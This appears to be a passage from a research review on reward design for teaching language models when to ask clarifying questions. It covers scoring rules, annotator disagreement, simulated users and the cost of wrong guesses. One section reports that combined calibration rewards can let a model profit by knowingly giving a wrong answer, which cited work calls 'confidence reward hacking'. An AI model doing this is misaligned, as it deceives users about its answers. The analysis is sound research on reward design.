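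The scores may also be inflated because Zhang and colleagues' simulated users are told the expected answer, which a real person asking a question usually doesn't know. Always asking raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on questions with a single answer, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when a question is unambiguous. Part of that gain may come from hints in the replies. Zhang and colleagues threw out replies that contained the answer, but someone who knows that the answer is John Lennon can still say that they mean the song's co-writer. Such hints would also make clarifying questions look more useful during training. CIGAsk's simulated users instead receive the intended question and an instruction not to give any figures.

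### Which intents are in the sample?

The double-turn method needs no label to assign the reward, but it needs a list of users. If nobody on the list means American football, a direct answer about soccer satisfies everyone and the model learns not to ask. If one person does, a clarifying question can score higher than the direct answer. Whether the model learns to ask therefore depends largely on whose intents are included, much as it depended on the label in CIGAsk.

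About 10% of NQ-Open's training questions have several distinct answers, compared with 42% of its development questions. This is probably because fewer people annotated each training question, not because the training questions are so much clearer. For the other 90% of training questions, there is only one simulated user, and a clarifying question can beat a direct answer only if the direct answer was wrong and the user's reply helps the model correct it.

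The lists also differ from AmbigQA's, even for the same questions:

| Question | NQ-Open's answers | AmbigQA's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who sings in the background of "Gold Digger"? | Ray Charles; Jamie Foxx | Jamie Foxx |
| How much does a 2004 Chevy Cavalier weigh? | A range in kilograms; the same range in pounds | The range in pounds |
| In which season of *Grey's Anatomy* do Meredith and Derek get married? | Season 7 | Season 5; Season 7 |

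NQ-Open's answers give the Cavalier question two simulated users, who want the same fact in different units. A model could win their approval by asking which unit they prefer, although most people would find that irritating and would rather see both figures. The *Grey's Anatomy* question has only one simulated user, who accepts "Season 7", so the model has no reason to ask for clarification, but it would have one with AmbigQA's list of answers.

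Each distinct answer becomes one simulated user, so a reading that one person in a hundred has in mind counts as much as the most common one. Even if the simulated users matched the real proportions, a direct answer that satisfied 99 out of 100 would score 0.99 and lose to a question that satisfied all of them. Saving the user a turn only breaks exact ties. In practice, the method is rather like taking the union of annotators' lists, since one person's unusual reading can be enough to make the model ask. The main protection against far-fetched readings is that a language model often can't answer them correctly even after the user has explained.

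### Later work on outcome-based rewards

Several later methods also reward a question for what happens after it, though not all of them derive from the double-turn method. Khebour and Krishnaswamy describe CollabLLM (2025) as rewarding replies for their effects on simulated future turns. According to Li and colleagues, InfoPO (2026) rewards a question based on how much the user's reply changes what the model is likely to do next. Ambiguity labels don't appear in either description.

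CIGAsk combines information gain with a bonus based on ambiguity labels. Li and colleagues argue that information gain measures how much each question helped, whereas double-turn preferences provide only a binary signal. But without the label bonus, their model asked about only 17.1% of the ambiguous PACIFIC questions.

Li and colleagues also compare CIGAsk with a method from late 2025 that trains models through collaborative self-play, with an adjustable penalty for asking. On PACIFIC, this method asked for clarification on 42.9% of the ambiguous questions and 20.6% of the clear ones. Developers can adjust the penalty to make a model ask more or less often without relabelling any data. Neither the double-turn method's tie-break nor CIGAsk's fixed bonus allows this once training is finished.

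## What should the reward be for a contested request?

Six of the ten annotators who judged "Move my dentist appointment to next Friday" called it ambiguous, and four called it clear. A developer who trains on that request has to decide how much to reward the model for asking which Friday the user means and how much to reward it for picking one. The labels don't specify these rewards, and two simple calculations with invented figures illustrate how much depends on them.

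### How a split becomes all or nothing

Suppose a share q of annotators would call a request ambiguous. Asking earns 1 if the label is "ambiguous" and loses k if it is "clear". Answering earns 0 either way.

If a large panel votes on the label, asking pays whenever q is above 1/2. The size of k makes no difference to which requests the model learns to ask about. If each training example instead carries the verdict of one randomly chosen annotator, asking earns on average

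q × 1 − (1 − q) × k = q(1 + k) − k

which is positive only when q is above k/(1 + k).

If q = 0.6 and k = 2, the majority label is "ambiguous", so asking earns 1. With sampled labels, asking earns 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 on average, which is worse than the 0 for answering, because asking is now better only when q is above 2/3. Given the same annotators, majority labels would therefore train a model always to ask about such a request, while sampled labels would train it never to ask.

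With sampled labels, the average reward changes linearly with how often the model asks, so the best policy is either to always ask or to never ask. Always asking averages −0.2, asking 60% of the time averages −0.12, and never asking averages 0, so sampled labels don't make the model ask 60% of the time.

Asking 60% of the time would be a poor goal anyway. A user who sent the same request every few months would sometimes get a question and sometimes a silent guess, for no reason she could see. It is more useful to use k to set a threshold for asking. A developer who wants the model to ask when more than a share t of annotators see an ambiguity can use sampled labels and set k to t/(1 − t). CIGAsk's bonus, before the training algorithm rescales it, is equivalent to k = 1/2, so its nominal threshold is one third.

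### Paying the model to state the split

The 60% is still worth knowing, and a developer can reward the model for reporting it. The model states a probability r that an annotator would say "ambiguous", and the reward depends on how close r is to the verdict. A scoring rule is called proper if the model does best on average by stating the true probability. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for "ambiguous" and 0 for "clear". Used as a penalty, it averages

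q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The model controls only the first term, which is zero when r equals q. For the dentist request, stating 0.6 gives an average penalty of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for stating 1 and 0.60 for stating 0. So sampled labels do preserve the split if the model has to predict the verdict instead of acting on it.

There is good evidence that such rewards work for a related task. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer a question and state its confidence in the answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty for the stated confidence. They removed supporting paragraphs from some of the test questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers, and the two models were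 about equally accurate (62.1% and 63.0%). On six other datasets, the gaps were 0.21 and 0.46. However, the model was predicting whether its own answers were correct, and annotators' opinions about a request may be harder to predict.

A plain reward of 1 or 0 can also distort the probabilities of a model that chooses from a fixed list of options. *SanSi* (2026) explains that such a reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one option, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) expects overconfidence as a result. Both describe correcting this by subtracting the probability the model gave its choice from the reward. A correct choice made with probability 0.9 then earns 0.1, and a wrong one loses 0.9. On average, training then follows the Brier score. But annotators' verdicts are known labels, and *Narrow Decision Models* points out that when the labels are known, a developer can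 apply the scoring rule directly and avoid the noise of reinforcement learning.

A proper scoring rule can create bad incentives when a developer adds it to another reward. Damani and colleagues show that with a logarithmic penalty, a model can do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong. Suppose its best answer has a 60% chance of being right. Giving that answer and stating 0.6 earns 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0 earns 0. With the Brier penalty, the honest answer earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average, so the problem doesn't arise. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies a wider family of combined rewards and reports "confidence reward hacking" on practical datasets.

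A model that correctly reports how annotators split still has to decide whether to ask or act. Su and Cardie found that models often recognised an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answered when given only the question. Retrieved passages made them even less likely to ask. A model could therefore report 0.6 for the dentist request and then move the appointment without checking with the user.

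### What a wrong guess costs

The second calculation does not involve annotators. Let p be the probability that the user means the most likely reading. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −L. Asking a clarifying question subtracts c for the user's time and irritation, but it reveals which reading the user means, so the answer that follows is right.

Answering at once is worth p − (1 − p)L on average, and asking is worth 1 − c. Asking is therefore better when

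(1 − p)(1 + L) > c

Here 1 − p is the chance of guessing wrong. The user's loss from a wrong guess is 1 + L, because she suffers the harm and misses the right answer.

Suppose p = 0.95 and c = 0.2. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the left side is 0.05 × 2 = 0.10, which is less than 0.2, so the assistant should answer. If the penalty is 9, the left side is 0.05 × 10 = 0.50, so the assistant should ask. The phrase "next Friday" has the same readings in both cases, but the first might be a private reminder and the second a dental appointment that took months to get.

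This rule doesn't depend on the share of annotators who see an ambiguity. All ten annotators might see both Fridays, and the assistant should still set the reminder without asking. A question about "TEST" in the Adobe assistant could be worth asking even if few annotators saw a second meaning. A label-based reward also applies a single k to every request, regardless of how serious a mistake would be.

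*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a more general version of this rule. Its agent estimates how likely each possible intent is, imagines the replies to a question, and calculates how much better its best action would be, on average, after a reply. It asks only if that improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. In one test, correctly guessing an animal was worth 1 and correctly diagnosing a patient was worth 10. The method needs no training, and it matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

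The agent did badly when the penalty for asking was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.2 per question, it averaged −0.96, while never asking would have earned 0. An agent with accurate estimates shouldn't, on average, lose more by asking than it gains, so this one probably overestimated how much it would learn. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diagnoses than for animals. They acknowledge that a fixed penalty per question is a simplification, since a fifth question may well annoy someone more than the first.

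The assumption that a question settles the matter is also optimistic. *CAPTURE* (2026), which studies personalised assistants, allows for wrong replies from the user. If replies point to the wrong reading with probability e and the assistant always follows them, the condition becomes (1 − p − e)(1 + L) > c. In the high-stakes example, an error rate of 4% would reduce the left side from 0.50 to 0.10, and asking would no longer be worthwhile. An assistant could do better by weighing the reply against its earlier estimate of which reading is correct. *CAPTURE* does not claim to establish how accurate real replies are.

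### When one reading dominates

*Clarify When Necessary* also argues that an ambiguity label is not enough to decide when to ask. "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but few people who say it mean that. The paper's method, Intent-Sim, tries to measure how evenly a request's meanings are spread. A language model writes a clarifying question and then plays the user, answering it ten times. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing. The score is the entropy of the groups:

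H = −Σ s × log₂ s

where s is each group's share of the answers. For "There, on the trunk", the simulated replies split 60–40 between the back of a car and a storage chest, which gives 0.97 bits. For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", they split 80–20 between awards won and nominations, or 0.72 bits. The first is therefore a better candidate for a question.

Unlike the outcome rule, entropy doesn't depend on how bad a mistake would be, and it rises with the number of rare readings even if the chance of a wrong guess stays the same. If 60% of users mean one thing and the rest are spread evenly over eight others, entropy is 2.17 bits, more than twice the figure for a 60–40 split. The likeliest guess is wrong 40% of the time in both cases, so the outcome rule treats them alike as long as one question would settle either.

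Intent-Sim didn't predict very well which answers a clarification would improve. Its AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.63 across six combinations of model and task; guessing gives 0.50. The models were GPT-3 and Llama 2, so current models may well do better.

A more useful result for designing rewards is that the measured benefit of asking depended on how common each reading was assumed to be among users. Clarifying every question raised GPT-3's score on AmbigQA by 10.0 points when the intents came from earlier annotators' answers, and by 18.1 points when every listed reading counted equally. Equal weighting made clarification look more valuable in five of the six comparisons on question answering and inference. The double-turn method also weights readings equally, because it simulates one user for each distinct answer.

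### How people decide whether to ask

In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people make a similar trade-off. In their first experiment, 125 participants chose replies to questions such as a bar customer's "What drinks do you have?" They could list every drink, list only one type, or ask what the customer wanted. The bar had either four or eight drinks, and the customer was either equally likely to want each type or almost certain to want one particular type.

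Uncertainty about the customer made participants ask more often only when the list was long. When it was short, they tended to give the whole list instead. Giving every answer is sensible for questions like the one about red bell peppers in AmbigQA, where one short reply covers every reading.

The second experiment used instructions, such as a friend saying "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to open each cabinet or to ask which one. The average rating for asking rose about 20 points from no uncertainty to two options, then stayed the same with three. When mistakes would be more serious, for example when the task was to break down a door with a sledgehammer, the rating for asking rose another 4.5 points and the rating for acting fell 6.6.

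Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that any uncertainty may be enough to make people consider asking. But two identical cabinets leave someone with a 50% chance of being wrong, so the cabinet results can't show whether people would ask if the chance were 5%. The first experiment is a little more informative, since participants with a long list asked less when the customer almost certainly wanted one type of drink.

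They explain the first experiment's results with a model based on expected regret, which is how much worse the best available action is, on average, than what someone with full information could do. In the dentist calculation, expected regret is (1 − p)(1 + L). The model fitted participants' choices better than versions that ignored either uncertainty or the effort of a full answer. But the experiments didn't vary the cost of asking, and participants imagined asking a question, not answering one, so the results give little idea of what c should be for an assistant's users.

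*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found no strong correlation between linguistic ambiguity and clarifying questions in conversations where one person instructs another on placing coloured blocks. People mostly asked about details the task required, such as a block's colour or which way a row should face. An annotator looking for words with two meanings could easily miss that such details are missing.

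### What a question does to the next answer

A question can affect how carefully the user reads the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people each worked through three everyday decisions with an assistant. Half answered two clarifying questions before each response. Two of the three responses broke a requirement stated in the scenario. For example, someone who needed a smart lock within a week might say she preferred to install it herself, and the assistant would recommend a self-install lock that took two weeks to arrive.

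Participants who had answered questions accepted 52% of the flawed responses unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading each response, compared with 81 for the others, but were more satisfied with the assistant. They also reported noticing fewer of the planted errors (40% against 50%), though this difference was not statistically significant. Participants who had answered questions named the planted error in 23% of cases when a question had touched on that part of the decision, and in 37% when none had.

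Some of the extra acceptance may have been reasonable, because the responses matched the preferences participants had just given. Without questions, the assistant chose between the preferences at random. Zheng and colleagues can't separate the effect of a better fit from the effect of being asked. Either way, a reward based on acceptance would give questions credit when users accept flawed answers.

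The penalty for asking, c, could include this effect. Suppose one answer in ten contains an unrelated error, and a question makes the user 13 percentage points more likely to miss it. If each missed error carries a penalty of 10, c rises by 0.1 × 0.13 × 10 = 0.13, from 0.20 to 0.33. Asking gains 0.50 in the high-stakes example, so it is still worthwhile, but by a smaller margin.

### Leaving contested requests out, or accepting either action

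The simplest option is to exclude contested requests from training, which avoids teaching the model a verdict that another panel would reverse. But users will still send such requests, and the ClariEdge results suggest that a model trained only on easier requests will handle contested ones badly. Exclusion also ignores the stakes, so it would remove the dentist request but keep a trivial request that everyone found ambiguous.

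A developer could instead keep the contested requests and give full marks for either asking or answering. This seems fair to annotators on both sides, and it might be adequate when mistakes do little harm. But an algorithm like GRPO does not update the model on a request when every attempt earns the same reward, so the model would keep doing what it already does, which is usually to answer. In the high-stakes example, answering is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50 and asking is worth 0.80, so the model would usually make the worse choice.

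### Rewarding one annotator at a time

With sampled labels, a minority's verdicts still count towards the average, and the developer can set the threshold openly through k. This improves on majority voting if the aim is to reflect annotators' opinions.

The share of annotators who see a second reading isn't the same as the share of users who mean it, and collecting more verdicts doesn't bring the two closer. Asking each annotator which Friday she would have meant would help more. Rewarding the model for satisfying each of them would then make the reward outcome-based.

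### Answering with the assumption stated

The assistant could also reply, "I've moved it to Friday the 16th. Tell me if you meant the 9th." The user gets an immediate answer and a chance to correct it. The value of this depends on how often she catches a wrong assumption. Suppose she catches half of them, correcting one costs her 0.2, and she can do so before any harm results. With p = 0.95, the average values are:

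| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer silently | Ask first | Answer and state the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.945 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.745 |

When mistakes are minor, stating the assumption is the best of the three options. When they are serious, stating the assumption is better than asking only if the user catches more than about 61% of wrong assumptions. Zheng and colleagues' participants reported noticing 40% to 50% of the planted errors, so 61% may be optimistic. But those errors were buried in responses of about 200 words, and a clearly marked assumption should be easier to spot. If the surgery gives the old appointment away at once, even a careful reader will notice the mistake too late to keep it.

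The model also has to recognise that it is making an assumption. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed or blurred details in queries to agents that search the web and write long reports. The agents had trouble recognising that critical information was missing, and even when they recognised it, they often went ahead without asking. Their reports met users' needs less well, but the cited sources supported the claims about as well as they did with the original queries. A user could not have spotted the problem by checking the references, and a reward based on citations would not have penalised it.

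A model relies less on choosing the right assumption if it lists several interpretations and answers each one. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* gives the example of a request for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers. The model can write both database queries and let the user choose, but it can't move one appointment to two Fridays. The paper also suggests that clarifying questions may be more suitable when a request has more than five readings. The paper's reward depends on how many answers annotators supplied, so contested judgments still affect what the model learns.

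### Rewarding only results

Outcome-based rewards come closest to what the user cares about, and in some settings they remove the need for anyone to judge ambiguity. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a test in which an agent makes a plan while a human operator knows facts that aren't in the records. Because the plan solves an optimisation problem, a program can calculate how much worse it could turn out if a given fact stayed hidden. The test also includes facts that don't affect the plan, to check whether the agent wastes questions on them. Few everyday requests can be written as an optimisation problem, but automated tests provide something similar for software.

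Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) had GPT-5 remove information from reports of software problems, which cut a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. They measured which kinds of missing information were most strongly associated with failure. Error messages seemed to matter most, although the ranking was uncertain. They then trained a small model with a reward for asking about the important kinds and for asking questions that a user could plausibly answer. The agent solved 36.8% of the problems with this model's questions, the same as with GPT-5's, but the small model asked an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The reward didn't depend directly on passing the tests, but its priorities came from test results rather than ambiguity labels.

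GPT-5 also played the user in that study and could see the original report. Vijayvargiya and colleagues accept that real users may know more or less than the report contains. A more serious difficulty for contested requests, which also affects the double-turn method, is that somebody has to decide how often the simulated user means each reading. When researchers have deleted a detail from a software problem, they can settle this from the original report, but they have nothing comparable for "next Friday". A developer who uses annotators' lists of readings instead brings back the disagreement that the reward was supposed to avoid.

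Suppose 95% of users mean the later Friday, but the simulator gives both Fridays equal weight. The model will learn to ask even when the penalty for a mistake is only 1, and the average reward across real users will be 0.80 instead of 0.90. If the simulator leaves out the nearer Friday, the model will learn never to ask. When the penalty is 9, the average reward will then be 0.50 instead of 0.80. Leaving out a real minority loses 0.30 here, three times the 0.10 lost by exaggerating it, so when the penalty for mistakes is high it seems safer to include a doubtful reading than to drop it.

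We can accept this weakness more easily than those of the other options, because the simulator's proportions often don't need to be exact. If the penalty is 0.2 for asking and 9 for a mistake, asking is right whenever p, the share of users who mean the later Friday, is below 0.98. Annotators whose estimates of p range from 0.60 to 0.95 would all reach the same policy. If the penalty for a mistake is only 1, the threshold is 0.90, which falls inside that range, so the developer needs a better estimate. But an error there also does less harm. If p is really 0.95, an unnecessary question leaves the user 0.10 worse off, and if p is really 0.85, failing to ask does the same.
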